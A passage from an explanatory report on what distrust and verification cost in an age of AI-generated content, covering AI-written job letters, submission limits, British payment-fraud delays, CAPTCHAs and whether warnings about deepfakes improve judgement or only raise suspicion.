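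The experiment produced both outcomes. Among writers from English-speaking countries, novices gained more from ChatGPT, and evaluators' squared errors rose by about 19 per cent. Among writers from countries such as France, Mexico, Poland and South Korea, experts gained more, and errors fell by about 16 per cent. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts with limited English can guide ChatGPT using the English terms of their trade, while novices can't. The difference between the two groups was statistically clear for squared errors but not for evaluators' uncertainty. If the difference holds up, an employer who rejects every application written with AI could lose useful evidence about foreign applicants.

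### Recruiters who can't spot AI

The Freelancer.com studies cover small jobs that employers often fill within days. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues studied applications for permanent jobs. In spring 2024 they had 137 students at two Dutch universities write cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Only some of the students could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the four firms graded the letters without knowing about the experiment.

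Job application letters that students wrote with ChatGPT got slightly better grades, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and weaker letters improved most. But recruiters were no more likely to want to interview these students. ChatGPT improved the opening and closing paragraphs, while recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's reasons for wanting the job. ChatGPT removed more than a third of the language errors, but it used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. With only 137 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on interviews. The students used GPT-3.5, and newer models may be better at explaining why someone wants a job.

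In a second experiment, 401 recruiters read some of the same letters. They did no better than chance at telling which writers had used ChatGPT. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues told the recruiters who had used it, the recruiters gave the best letters higher marks if the applicant had written them without AI, and were more likely to invite that applicant to the next stage. The information made no consistent difference for average and poor letters. A good writer could therefore gain from proving that she wrote her letter without AI, but an ordinary application gives her no way to prove it.

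Abbas Nejad and colleagues also built a model of the whole labour market, in which firms that expect inflated letters give every letter less weight. They estimate that this reduces the market's efficiency by up to 0.8 per cent. That is close to the 1 per cent in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, though both figures depend on assumptions about how employers adapt.

Employers who use software to screen application letters could reward applicants for using the same program to write them. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues asked ChatGPT to grade letters, it gave higher marks than recruiters did to those it had helped write, even though it hadn't been told which ones they were.

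### Limits on what strangers may send

An employer who no longer trusts letters can hold interviews. But funders, software projects and conferences have to read what people send them, and some have begun to limit submissions.

The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, announced in July 2025 that it would accept no more than six grant applications a year from any lead researcher. Some researchers had sent more than 40 in a single round, and the agency suspected that AI had written part of them. The limit probably excludes few honest applicants, because few researchers had been sending more than six a year, and it treats newcomers and established researchers alike.

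Volunteers who maintain curl, a free program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026. They had paid more than $100,000 for such reports since 2019. According to Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, the share of reports that described a real flaw had dropped from over 15 per cent to under 5 per cent by 2025. Ending the payments removed a reason to send bad reports, and anyone could still report a flaw for free. The project may also have lost reports from skilled strangers who needed the money, but nobody can count the flaws they would have found.

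Academic conferences have a harder problem, because AI can also write good papers. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026), the computer scientist Uriel Feige observes that more papers are being done almost entirely by AI and are comparable in quality to those at major conferences. Rejecting bad papers would therefore not be enough to reduce the load, and a good paper no longer proves that its authors understand the subject.

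STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited authors to five submissions each for its 2027 edition. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. In November 2026 the public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions. The five-paper limit does not restrict people who submit one or two papers each, and they can still double the total.

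The video may be more useful than the limit because it takes more work for someone who doesn't understand the proof. They have to learn it first, while someone who understands it can explain it in an afternoon. Publishing the names also gives authors a reason not to submit work they can't defend. But reviewers who see the names may favour people they have heard of, which would hurt an unknown author with a good proof. The public list doesn't include such authors who decided not to submit, so it can't be used to count them.

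The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference, directly restricts submissions from outsiders. For 2027, established authors may submit up to 20 papers, but "new authors", who have never published at a major conference on AI or a few related fields, may submit only one. A senior chemist who is new to these conferences and has two good machine learning papers could submit only one of them, while an established author could submit 20 poor ones.

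There is a reasonable argument for treating new authors differently. If everyone could submit 20 papers, someone with many AI-written papers could spread them over several invented names. A limit of one makes each new name less useful. Checking identities would deal with invented names more directly, but would place some burden on honest authors. ICLR could also test whether its rule keeps out good papers by letting a random group of new authors submit two papers and comparing reviewers' scores for these papers with scores for everyone else's.

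## What does it cost to verify everyone?

An institution that doesn't want to refuse strangers can check each one instead. A bank can question a payment before releasing it, and a website can make visitors solve a puzzle. These checks take up honest people's time, block some of them by mistake, and make others give up.

### A check on 10,000 payments

Suppose a bank's customers make 10,000 payments to people they have never paid before. Ten are scams that would cost the victims £1,000 each, roughly the British average. The bank's software holds 30 of the 10,000 payments, including five of the scams, and staff talk all five victims out of paying. The check delays five legitimate payments for every scam it stops. FF News' *Pay.UK’s Fraud Detection Pilot Exceeds Expectations, Detecting Over £112m Worth of Fraud* reports the same ratio for a trial by the operator of Britain's main payment systems.

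If each review costs the bank £10 and each delay costs an honest customer £30 in time and worry, the check costs £1,050 and saves £5,000. The table compares this check with three alternatives, assuming that an honest payment is worth £20 to the payer, people's time is worth £15 an hour, and asking every customer a one-minute question would stop two scams.

| Policy | Fraud losses | Cost of checks or refusals | Total |
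|---|---|---|---|
| Let every payment through | £10,000 | £0 | £10,000 |
| Ask everyone a one-minute question | £8,000 | £2,500 | £10,500 |
| Hold 30 suspicious payments | £5,000 | £1,050 | £6,050 |
| Refuse every payment | £0 | £199,800 | £199,800 |

Holding the suspicious payments is worthwhile as long as a delay costs an honest customer less than £188. If two of the 25 honest customers give up and each lose a bargain worth £500, the total rises to £7,050, which is still less than with no check.

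Scams are rarer among payments in general. In 2021, one in 10,188 transfers over Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant payment system, was a scam, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association. So 10,000 ordinary payments include about one scam. The British government's best estimate is that banks' software flags 12 of them. If one of those 12 is the scam, checking them all is worthwhile as long as the delay costs each of the 11 honest customers less than £80. If the software catches only half of scams, that limit drops to about £33. Asking everyone the one-minute question would cost £2,500 and save at most £1,000, so a check on every customer has to be very quick to be worthwhile.

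### Britain's power to delay payments

Until 30 October 2024, British banks had to deliver a transfer by the end of the next business day. They can now take up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is deceiving the payer. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains that the suspicion needs a factual basis and that an unusual payment isn't necessarily a suspicious one, so banks can't use the extra time to check every payment.

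The government estimated that the change would bring a net benefit of £87.7 million. RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an opinion from the committee that reviews such estimates, shows that £86.3 million of this was money banks would no longer have to reimburse to victims. The rest was fees that victims would avoid. The government discussed the risk of delaying honest payments but did not estimate its cost. A spreadsheet error in an early draft had overstated the number of alerts. Correcting it cut the estimate from 16–27 million a year to 2.7–16.4 million, which was the main reason the estimated yearly saving to business fell from £33.1 million to £9.3 million.

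Most alerts don't need four days. At one bank that was already holding payments for longer, staff resolved 92 per cent of confirmed scams on the same day and 5 per cent after the old deadline. These figures come from a paper in which UK Finance lobbied for the new power.

But the few slow cases can involve people's life savings. The same paper describes Mrs M, 82, who wanted to send £475,000 to a man she considered a good friend so he could buy a house. Her bank refused, and she kept proposing other ways to pay him. It took a police visit and her family to convince her that it was a romance scam. At £30 for each delay to an honest customer, preventing that one loss would justify nearly 16,000 delays. Honest customers can usually still make their payments a few days later, whereas money sent to a swindler is often never recovered.

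A delay doesn't always stop a fraud. A 76-year-old woman lost £262,000 to a fake bitcoin investment even though her bank blocked her account several times and police came to the branch. She went in each time to have the block removed. The bank believed the law at the time didn't let it hold her money any longer.

Banks also can't easily tell whether a cancelled payment was a fraud they prevented or an honest payment they lost. One bank that cancelled held payments after the next business day resolved 62 per cent of its alerts in time. Customers resubmitted the payments behind another 8 per cent, and the bank never learned what happened to the remaining 30 per cent. Some of those customers had probably realised they were dealing with a swindler, while others may have paid through a different bank or given up on an honest purchase.

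### What has happened to British fraud

Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in Britain in 2025, 4 per cent more than in 2024, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. Losses to scams in which victims make the transfer themselves rose by 19 per cent to £576.4 million. Banks returned £354.3 million of this, or 61 per cent, Seers reported for Reuters.

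Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims of these scams up to £85,000 each, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives a higher reimbursement rate of 88 per cent for the first year because it counts only losses the rules cover.

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to study the reimbursement rules. It found that monthly fraud losses over Faster Payments were about 21 per cent lower in the rules' first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Frontier Economics counts a scam when the victim pays, but UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim, so many investment scams in UK Finance's 2025 totals began before the rules did. Frontier Economics had no group of unaffected banks for comparison, so it couldn't measure how much of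 the fall the rules caused. The study also didn't cover the power to delay payments, so it can't show whether delays work.

Banks spent an extra £44–56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims. Subtracting this from the £73 million leaves a gain of £17–29 million, which Frontier Economics considers conservative because fraud would probably have grown without the rules. But the calculation leaves out delays to honest customers. Banks told Frontier Economics that they were holding more payments and asking more questions, but it received no comparable figures on how many honest payments they had delayed. If each extra delay cost even £10, between 1.7 and 2.9 million of them a year would cancel the gain.

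Scammers may also have moved to international transfers, which the rules don't cover. Losses to international transfer scams rose by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. If the rules caused all of that increase, they cost more than they saved, but Frontier Economics doesn't claim that they caused all of it.

Fraud harms its victims beyond the money they lose. In a survey of scam victims cited by Frontier Economics, 49 per cent trusted other people less afterwards and only 15 per cent reported no long-term effect. In figures published by the PSR, the British payments regulator, 31 per cent of fraud victims were buying less overall. A check that stops a scam can therefore prevent some distrust as well.

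### Who pays for a wrong delay

In July 2025 a woman the Financial Ombudsman Service calls Mrs K took a taxi with her children to buy a car from a private seller for £13,000. She couldn't get the payment to work, and an adviser at her bank, NatWest, told her to speak to the fraud team. She waited on hold for about an hour, never got through, and went home without the car. When she tried again that evening, the bank's software blocked the payment. Staff released it the next morning.

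The ombudsman, who settles disputes between customers and banks, decided that NatWest had been justified in blocking the payment, but the bank still had to pay her £169, including £69 for taxis. That is close to the £188 at which the check in the earlier example stops being worthwhile. Most delays cause much less trouble, but a bank that treated all its honest customers this way would do almost as much harm as the fraud it prevented.

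Banks usually pay very little for delaying an honest customer. Under the delay rule, they owe interest and charges that the delay directly causes, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. Suppose a review costs the sending bank £10 and a £1,000 scam would cost it £500 in reimbursement. The bank gains by holding any payment with more than a 2 per cent chance of being a scam. If we count the full £1,000 loss and a £30 cost to each honest customer delayed, the bank should hold only payments with more than about a 3.9 per cent chance. The thresholds differ because the bank doesn't bear all of these costs, which makes the rest an externality, though a bank that annoys too many customers will lose some of them.

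Some checks come close to blanket distrust. Payment Expert's *Locked out* (2026) reports a survey by a cryptocurrency trade group in which British banks blocked or delayed about 40 per cent of transactions. The group has an interest in a high figure, and fraudsters often ask for payment in cryptocurrency. The new liability rules, which Payment Expert blames, can't be the whole explanation, because they don't require banks to reimburse payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

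A delay can hurt business customers more because it may hold up wages or a property purchase. US card companies have long had a similar problem with purchases they wrongly decline. In 2015 the research firm Javelin estimated that these were worth $118 billion a year, compared with $9 billion lost to card fraud. The figures are old, and comparing them overstates the harm from declined purchases, because a shopper whose card fails can often use another. If shoppers abandoned a tenth of those purchases and each was worth 20 per cent more to the buyer and seller than it cost, the loss would be about $2.4 billion a year. Fraud would also have been higher if card companies had approved everything.

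### Checking the name on the account

Some checks are fast enough to use on almost everyone. When someone in Britain sets up a transfer, the bank compares the name they typed with the name on the receiving account. Banks make more than 65 million of these checks a month. The checks were originally meant to catch mistyped account numbers, and since they began, claims to recover money sent to the wrong account have fallen by 59 per cent.

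A mismatch is weak evidence of fraud. The Scottish Government found that roughly 5 per cent of checks by public bodies in 2025 gave a result that should prompt an investigation. That rate is equivalent to 500 in 10,000 checks, but only about one in 10,000 Faster Payments was a scam in 2021. The checks also helped honest payers. In 12 per cent of the mismatches, the account didn't exist, and correcting those payments in advance saved about 60 hours of staff time.

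A matching name doesn't prove that a payment is safe, because a swindler can tell the victim the real name on the account. Extra checks on the payer may drive honest people away. One payment company told Frontier Economics that the share of customers who completed a purchase fell by about ten percentage points after a bank made them use a card reader the first time they paid a shop by bank transfer. Some of the customers who dropped out will have paid another way.

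### Puzzles for people and programs

A CAPTCHA is a test that people are supposed to pass and computer programs to fail, such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) timed more than 3,600 people at the University of California, Irvine, mostly students who didn't know they were in a study. Google's reCAPTCHA took them 3.53 seconds on average. Those who only had to tick a box took 1.85 seconds, and the roughly one in five who also had to solve an image puzzle took 10.4 seconds.

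At that rate, 10,000 visitors to a website would spend just under ten hours on the test, worth $74 at the study's wage of $7.50 an hour. Searles and colleagues estimate that people worldwide had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, worth $6.1 billion. Their estimate assumes that people solved 100 million puzzles a day, based on a 2010 figure for the number of daily users. About 60 per cent of the hours come from an older test with distorted text, which they assume took 9.8 seconds each time.

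A website can lose more money when visitors leave than their wasted time is worth. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023), another study from the same university, found that between 18 and 45 per cent of people offered pay for online tasks that included these tests gave up after seeing the first one, depending on the pay and the task. Customers who want to buy something may be more patient. But if only 1 per cent of 10,000 visitors left and each was worth $1 to the website, it would lose $100, more than the $74 that everyone's time was worth.

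These tests also let many programs through. One published attack passed the tick-box test every time, in 1.4 seconds, while the test made about a fifth of the students solve an image puzzle as well. Another attack solved 85 per cent of the image puzzles, against 93 per cent for the students. The test can still stop crude programs, so Searles, Prapty and Tsudik go a little too far when they conclude that it provides no security, but it is poor at stopping well-made ones.

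Some email services tried a similar test in the early 2000s. EarthLink, an American internet provider, let its customers hold messages from unknown senders until the sender replied to an automatic request. Receivers saw less spam, but honest senders had to do extra work, and some never noticed the request. Shops' computers couldn't reply, so receipts and tickets got stuck. If two people used such systems, each system could hold the other's request.

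Spammers also used other people's addresses, so the requests often went to people who had sent nothing. Someone who received 100 forged messages could unknowingly send 100 unwanted emails to strangers. Many people therefore came to see these requests as another kind of spam, and the systems never became common.

### Calling back after a fake video meeting

In May 2024 the British engineering firm Arup confirmed it was the company in the Hong Kong case Ferrara describes. The employee had made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Companies can avoid this by requiring staff to call head office, on a number already on file, before they pay.

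Callbacks cost little because staff need to make them only for risky requests. If a company gets 200 requests a year to change a supplier's bank details, and each call takes two people ten minutes, it spends about 67 hours a year on them, or roughly $2,700 at $40 an hour. In March 2025 a finance director in Singapore sent $499,000 to fraudsters after a video call with fake executives. The director became suspicious when they asked for another $1.4 million, and police recovered the money. The callbacks would pay for themselves if they prevented one $499,000 loss in 180 years.

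Callbacks also protect against older tricks that need no AI, such as a forged email asking staff to pay a supplier through a new account. But callbacks are harder to use with a new supplier, because nobody has a trusted number for it yet.

Requiring a second person to approve large payments helps only if that person checks separately. If a fake call fools one employee in ten, two employees who check independently will both be fooled one time in 100. If they watch the same call, the second approval may add almost nothing.

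Colleagues and relatives can also agree on a code word or ask about something that only the real person would know. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive got a call from someone imitating the chief executive's voice. When he asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up. Such checks take almost no time or money, but a code word is useless if a family forgets it or keeps it in an email account that a criminal can read. We also can't tell from individual successes how often these checks work, because companies don't publish most of the attempts against them.

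Employers have begun to verify job applicants by meeting them in person. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company was bringing back at least one in-person interview for applicants. Meeting in person makes it harder to send a fake candidate or get answers from an AI program. It also costs far more than a phone call and may exclude capable applicants who are disabled, care for a relative or need a visa to attend.

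### Who fails the checks, and how they can appeal

Someone without a passport or driving licence can fail an identity check, however honest they are. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Migrants may have documents that a foreign company's software doesn't recognise. They are also more likely to send money abroad, which British banks treat as a higher risk.

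People with valid documents can fail verification too. In 2024 Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues used 3,991 volunteers to test five commercial services that compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. One service that treated all groups about equally wrongly rejected roughly one person in ten. Another rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often than other people.

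In the study by Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, older people took longer over every type of CAPTCHA, by an average of 0.09 seconds for each year of age. A 70-year-old would therefore need about 4.5 seconds more than a 20-year-old. Blind people can't solve image puzzles, so reCAPTCHA offers an audio version. In 2017 researchers built a program that solved 85 per cent of the audio puzzles, so an alternative for disabled people can also let programs in. A website could offer staff help instead, but that costs money and makes disabled visitors wait.

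Some banks deliberately check older customers more. One told Frontier Economics that it concentrated on people who weren't very "tech savvy" and elderly customers with a lot of money in their accounts. This may protect the people with the most to lose, as it did Mrs M, but it also makes honest older customers answer more questions. Freezing an account can do more harm than delaying one payment. A consumer organisation described a fraud victim who could barely move and relied on online banking.

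British bank customers can complain to the bank and then to the ombudsman for free. Mrs K received compensation, but her deadline for accepting the decision was four months after she had tried to buy the car. In another case, the Financial Ombudsman Service accepted that a Barclays customer was genuine and had lost money because of the bank's checks. It ruled that the checks were not excessive, but admitted that it did not know how many frauds they had prevented. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman rejected a complaint from a man whose bank had refused to send $500,000 for gold while it made checks, according to Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman*. The customer said the delay had made the gold more expensive.

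Frontier Economics notes that the British ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays. This suggests most delays are tolerable, but people who gave up on a payment may not have thought it worth a complaint. Someone who can't get past a website's verification puzzle often has nobody to complain to.

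## Do warnings about fakes sharpen judgement or only raise suspicion?

If people could recognise fakes for themselves, institutions would need fewer of these checks. Schools, newspapers and social media companies have tried to teach this skill with tips, warnings and games. Such lessons can help people catch more fakes either by making them better at telling fake from genuine or by making them call more things fake, in which case they also reject more genuine items.

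### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell fakes from genuine items from the tendency to call things fake. Suppose every video gives a viewer some impression of fakeness. Fakes give a stronger impression on average, but some genuine videos seem faker than some fakes, so the viewer has to choose a cut-off and call everything above it fake. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions given by fake and genuine videos, in standard deviations. A viewer with a d′ of zero is guessing. Response bias, written c, describes where the viewer puts the cut-off.

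Researchers calculate both from H, the share of fakes that someone calls fake, and F, the share of genuine items that the same person calls fake:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A negative c means the person leans towards "fake", and a positive c towards "genuine".

The table shows an invented viewer who judges 100 fakes and 100 genuine items.

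| | Fakes caught | Genuine items rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 65 | 35 | 65% | 0.8 | 0 |
| After a warning | 80 | 53 | 64% | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| After good training | 80 | 20 | 80% | 1.7 | 0 |

The warning made the viewer more willing to call any item fake, but did not help the viewer tell fakes from genuine items. The viewer caught 15 more fakes and also rejected 18 more genuine items. A researcher who tested the viewer only on fakes would miss those rejections and conclude that the warning worked as well as the training.

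Half the items in this test are fake, as in most experiments. Suppose the same viewer sees 10,000 items, of which 100 are fake. Before the warning, the viewer catches 65 fakes and rejects 3,465 genuine items. After the warning, the viewer catches 15 more fakes and rejects another 1,782 genuine items. If believing a fake does ten times as much harm as rejecting a genuine item, the total harm rises from 3,815 units to 5,447. Believing everything would result in 1,000 units of harm.

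Even the trained viewer would do worse than that, at 2,180 units of harm, unless they also demanded stronger evidence before calling anything fake. With the best cut-off, the trained viewer would catch about 30 fakes and reject about 136 genuine items, reducing the harm to roughly 840 units. The untrained viewer's best policy is to accept almost everything, because a d′ of 0.8 is too low to pick out fakes when only one item in a hundred is fake.

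People don't reject a third of what they see outside a laboratory. Experimenters put them on guard by telling them to look for fakes, so the cut-off they use for calling something fake in a test is a poor guide to the one they use at home. Their sensitivity to the difference between real and fake is more likely to carry over, though someone who isn't looking for fakes may notice fewer clues.

### How well people detect synthetic media

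People judging photographs do about as well as the invented viewer does in the first row. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people without forensic training to judge the kind of pictures customers send with complaints, such as spoiled food or a dented car. They wrongly rejected 35.8 per cent of the real photographs and missed 34.6 per cent of the fakes. They caught only about half the fakes made by the two best image generators. They also rejected 51.3 per cent of real receipts, so a shop whose staff judged receipts by eye could refuse refunds to many honest customers. Participants did no better on their last five pictures than on their first five.

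Results for video are similar. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), people judged 18 videos each and got 62 per cent right on average, with a d′ of 0.66 and almost no bias towards either answer. Individual scores ranged from 22 to 100 per cent.

Voices are harder to judge. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested recordings of scam calls and found a sensitivity of about zero. Participants with some prior phishing education misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports one set of tests in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time, and correctly judged whether a voice was artificial only about 60 per cent of the time.

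For social media posts, *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) found that people were worst at recognising AI-written text and that they leaned towards "human". The listeners who heard the scam calls also leaned towards "human", so there is little sign in these tests that most people start out too suspicious. The results suggest that people have little ability to judge by eye or ear, so making them more suspicious will mostly make them reject more of everything.

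AI models can be better than people at telling real portraits from fake ones, but they have biases of their own. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 caught every fake portrait but rejected 22.7 per cent of real photographs as fake, and that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 68.2 per cent. The four older models that Tan and colleagues tested never rejected a real photograph, but they caught an average of only 5.9 per cent of the fakes from the best generator.

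A strong bias matters less if the detector is sensitive and its owner can correct the bias. Fable 5's answers imply a d′ of about 3.4. With a stricter cut-off for calling an item fake, a detector that good could catch about 85 of the 100 fakes in the earlier example while rejecting fewer than 90 of the 9,900 genuine items. But this d′ applies to portraits, and a newer image generator could lower it.

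### Genuine clips that look wrong

People who cannot hear a clip well have less evidence to judge it by. In *What I See is What I Hear*, by Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), 80 people each judged 30 short clips of politicians and newsreaders. Half the clips were genuine, and the rest had a fake face, a fake voice or both. The 49 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, some of whom used cochlear implants, wrongly rejected 29.7 per cent of the genuine clips, while the 31 hearing participants rejected 11.2 per cent. The groups differed much less on fakes, with deaf and hard-of-hearing participants catching 82.5 per cent and hearing participants 87.1 per cent.

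Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were less able than hearing participants to tell fake clips from genuine ones (a sensitivity of 1.47 compared with 2.35), and they leaned towards answering "fake" (a c of −0.20 compared with 0.04). If they had used the hearing group's cut-off, they would still have rejected about 22 per cent of genuine clips. So about 11 percentage points of the gap between the groups' rejection rates come from having less usable evidence, and about 8 from this leaning.

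A general warning could widen this gap. If a warning moved everyone's cut-off by half a standard deviation, as in the invented example, the share of genuine clips rejected would rise by about 12 percentage points among hearing viewers and about 19 among deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers. Pasternak and colleagues left out captions so that everyone judged the same material, and captions might change the result. Both groups did far better than people in the other studies, perhaps because the fakes came from free software available in early 2025.

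Poor equipment can also make honest speakers look fake. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, added a faint moving double image to a genuine educational video about viruses. Viewers found the altered video's message less credible, though the words were the same. Telling viewers to watch for visual glitches may therefore teach them to distrust people with bad cameras.

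### What warnings do

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested a warning on 1,396 Americans. Participants watched a clip of an actor posing as a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the genuine recording and half saw a version with a computer-generated face. Half of each group also read a warning above the clip that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said.

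Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the clip was a fake. The warning raised their ratings by 0.5 points for the fake and by 0.73 for the genuine clip. The difference between the two effects was not statistically clear, but if the warning had sharpened people's judgement, it should have raised ratings more for the fake.

A second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect abortion rights. Among 1,925 Americans who knew his party, the warning raised the share who thought the clip was fake from 24.2 to 34.6 per cent. With the warning, the share who said he had ever supported access to abortion also fell by 14 percentage points. The warning left people with a false belief about Romney's record, and other politicians could exploit the same doubt.

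These results may overstate what ordinary news coverage does. A sensible reader would treat a warning printed directly above a clip as a hint about that clip, but people usually read about deepfakes and watch politicians at different times. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which media-literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect.

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) gave 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two mock Facebook posts to read. Depending on the group, the posts contained fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. The control group's posts contained none of these. Everyone then took a separate test, rating the accuracy of several true and false claims.

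| Effect on American participants' accuracy ratings | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks that named who made the false claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| News coverage of misinformation, without context | −0.14 | −0.13 |

These trade-offs are worthwhile only if enough of the claims people meet are false. If believing a false claim and doubting a true one do equal harm, the fact-checks help on balance when more than about 23 per cent of claims are false, and the news coverage helps when more than about 47 per cent are. Hoes and colleagues argue that most people see far more reliable news than misinformation, so extra scepticism may do more harm than good.

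Some lessons do help, since both kinds of fact-check they tested made Americans better at telling true claims from false ones. Media-literacy tips for spotting fake news reduced Americans' belief in false claims by 0.14 points and had no clear effect on their belief in true ones. The coverage without context made Poles worse at telling true claims from false ones, and nothing had a clear effect in Hong Kong. A week later, all the effects in the United States had disappeared. A single lesson therefore does little lasting good or harm, though people who see alarming coverage every week may not have time to recover from it.

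### The dispute over training games

In *Bad News*, a free online game that more than a million people have played, the player learns the common tricks of misinformation by spreading it to win followers. Its designers compare the game to a vaccine, which protects people by exposing them to a weak dose of a disease. In early tests, players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game than before.

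Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. They used the full range of participants' ratings to compare judgement at many possible cut-offs for calling a headline false. When the true and false headlines were comparable, players became more inclined to call any headline false but no better at telling the two kinds apart.

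*Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, lists the game's effects study by study. In a typical study of 1,216 players, the game improved discrimination between true and false news by 0.02 standard deviations and shifted players' bias towards answering "false" by 0.37. In a study of 1,002 Indians, discrimination improved by 0.45, but everybody saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and the second set may have been easier.

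Seabrooke and colleagues repeated that study with 150 Indians and gave half of them the two sets in reverse order. They found no clear change in discrimination or bias. However, 150 people are too few to reveal a small gain, and each test contained only two true headlines, which made it a poor way to find out whether players had started to doubt true headlines.

The game's defenders answered with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos of this kind improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. But Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all the data came from the research group's own experiments. If those experiments shared a flaw, such as false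 headlines that were unrealistically obvious, adding more of them would not remove it. Stafford still thinks the analysis makes it more likely that the training works.

Feedback may determine whether a game teaches judgement or suspicion. Seabrooke and colleagues describe experiments by Leder and colleagues, who added exercises that told players whether their answers were right. In the most successful experiment, with 882 people, players' ability to tell true headlines from false ones improved by 0.19 standard deviations, and they became slightly less inclined to call headlines false. Seabrooke and colleagues consider such gains negligible, but their direction is consistent with the results of Fetchenhauer and Dunning's trust game, in which only full feedback corrected people's pessimism.

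Practice with labelled examples may work better than rules. Seabrooke and colleagues report that it markedly improved people's ability to tell real images from AI-generated ones. People may need constant retraining, because the next generator will make different mistakes.

### More trust in truth or less belief in falsehood?

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, used a simulation to compare two possible goals of lessons about fakes, raising trust in reliable news and reducing belief in misinformation. Their simulated public earned points for accepting reliable news and lost points for accepting misinformation. They concluded that because misinformation is a small part of what people read, even a slight rise in trust in reliable news does more good than a large fall in belief in misinformation.

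Suppose that 5 of every 100 stories are false, and that people believe 60 per cent of the true ones and 30 per cent of the false ones. They then believe 57 true stories and 1.5 false ones, and subtracting the second number from the first gives a score of 55.5. A campaign that ended all belief in false stories would add 1.5 points, while persuading people to believe 62 per cent of true stories instead of 60 would add 1.9.

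This result depends heavily on the assumption that 5 per cent of stories are false. If half were false, ending belief in them would add 15 points, and belief in true stories would have to rise by 30 percentage points to have the same effect. Estimates that misinformation is rare mostly come from studies of people's news reading before AI could write articles for almost nothing. Those estimates need checking, although cheap production doesn't by itself put more false stories in front of readers.

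The score also gives all mistakes equal weight, however harmful they are. If believing a false story did ten times as much harm as disbelieving a true one, the perfect campaign would be worth 15 points, as much as raising belief in true stories by about 16 percentage points. But Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting good evidence for COVID-19 vaccines does more harm than believing that 5G phone masts cause the disease.

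A campaign for trust might also make people believe more false stories. If 5 per cent of stories were false and the campaign raised belief in every story by one percentage point, the public would still gain unless believing a false story did more than 19 times as much harm as believing a true one did good. The simulation is a fairly good argument for trusting established news more, but not for trusting all unknown callers, because most of their calls may be unwanted, as they were for Huxiu's writer.

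### Honest writers under suspicion

Suspicion can also reduce trust in particular people. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people how much they trusted Airbnb hosts after reading their profiles. Participants trusted the hosts about as much when they believed AI had written all the profiles as when they believed people had. But when they thought AI had written only some of the profiles, they placed less trust in the hosts they suspected of using it.

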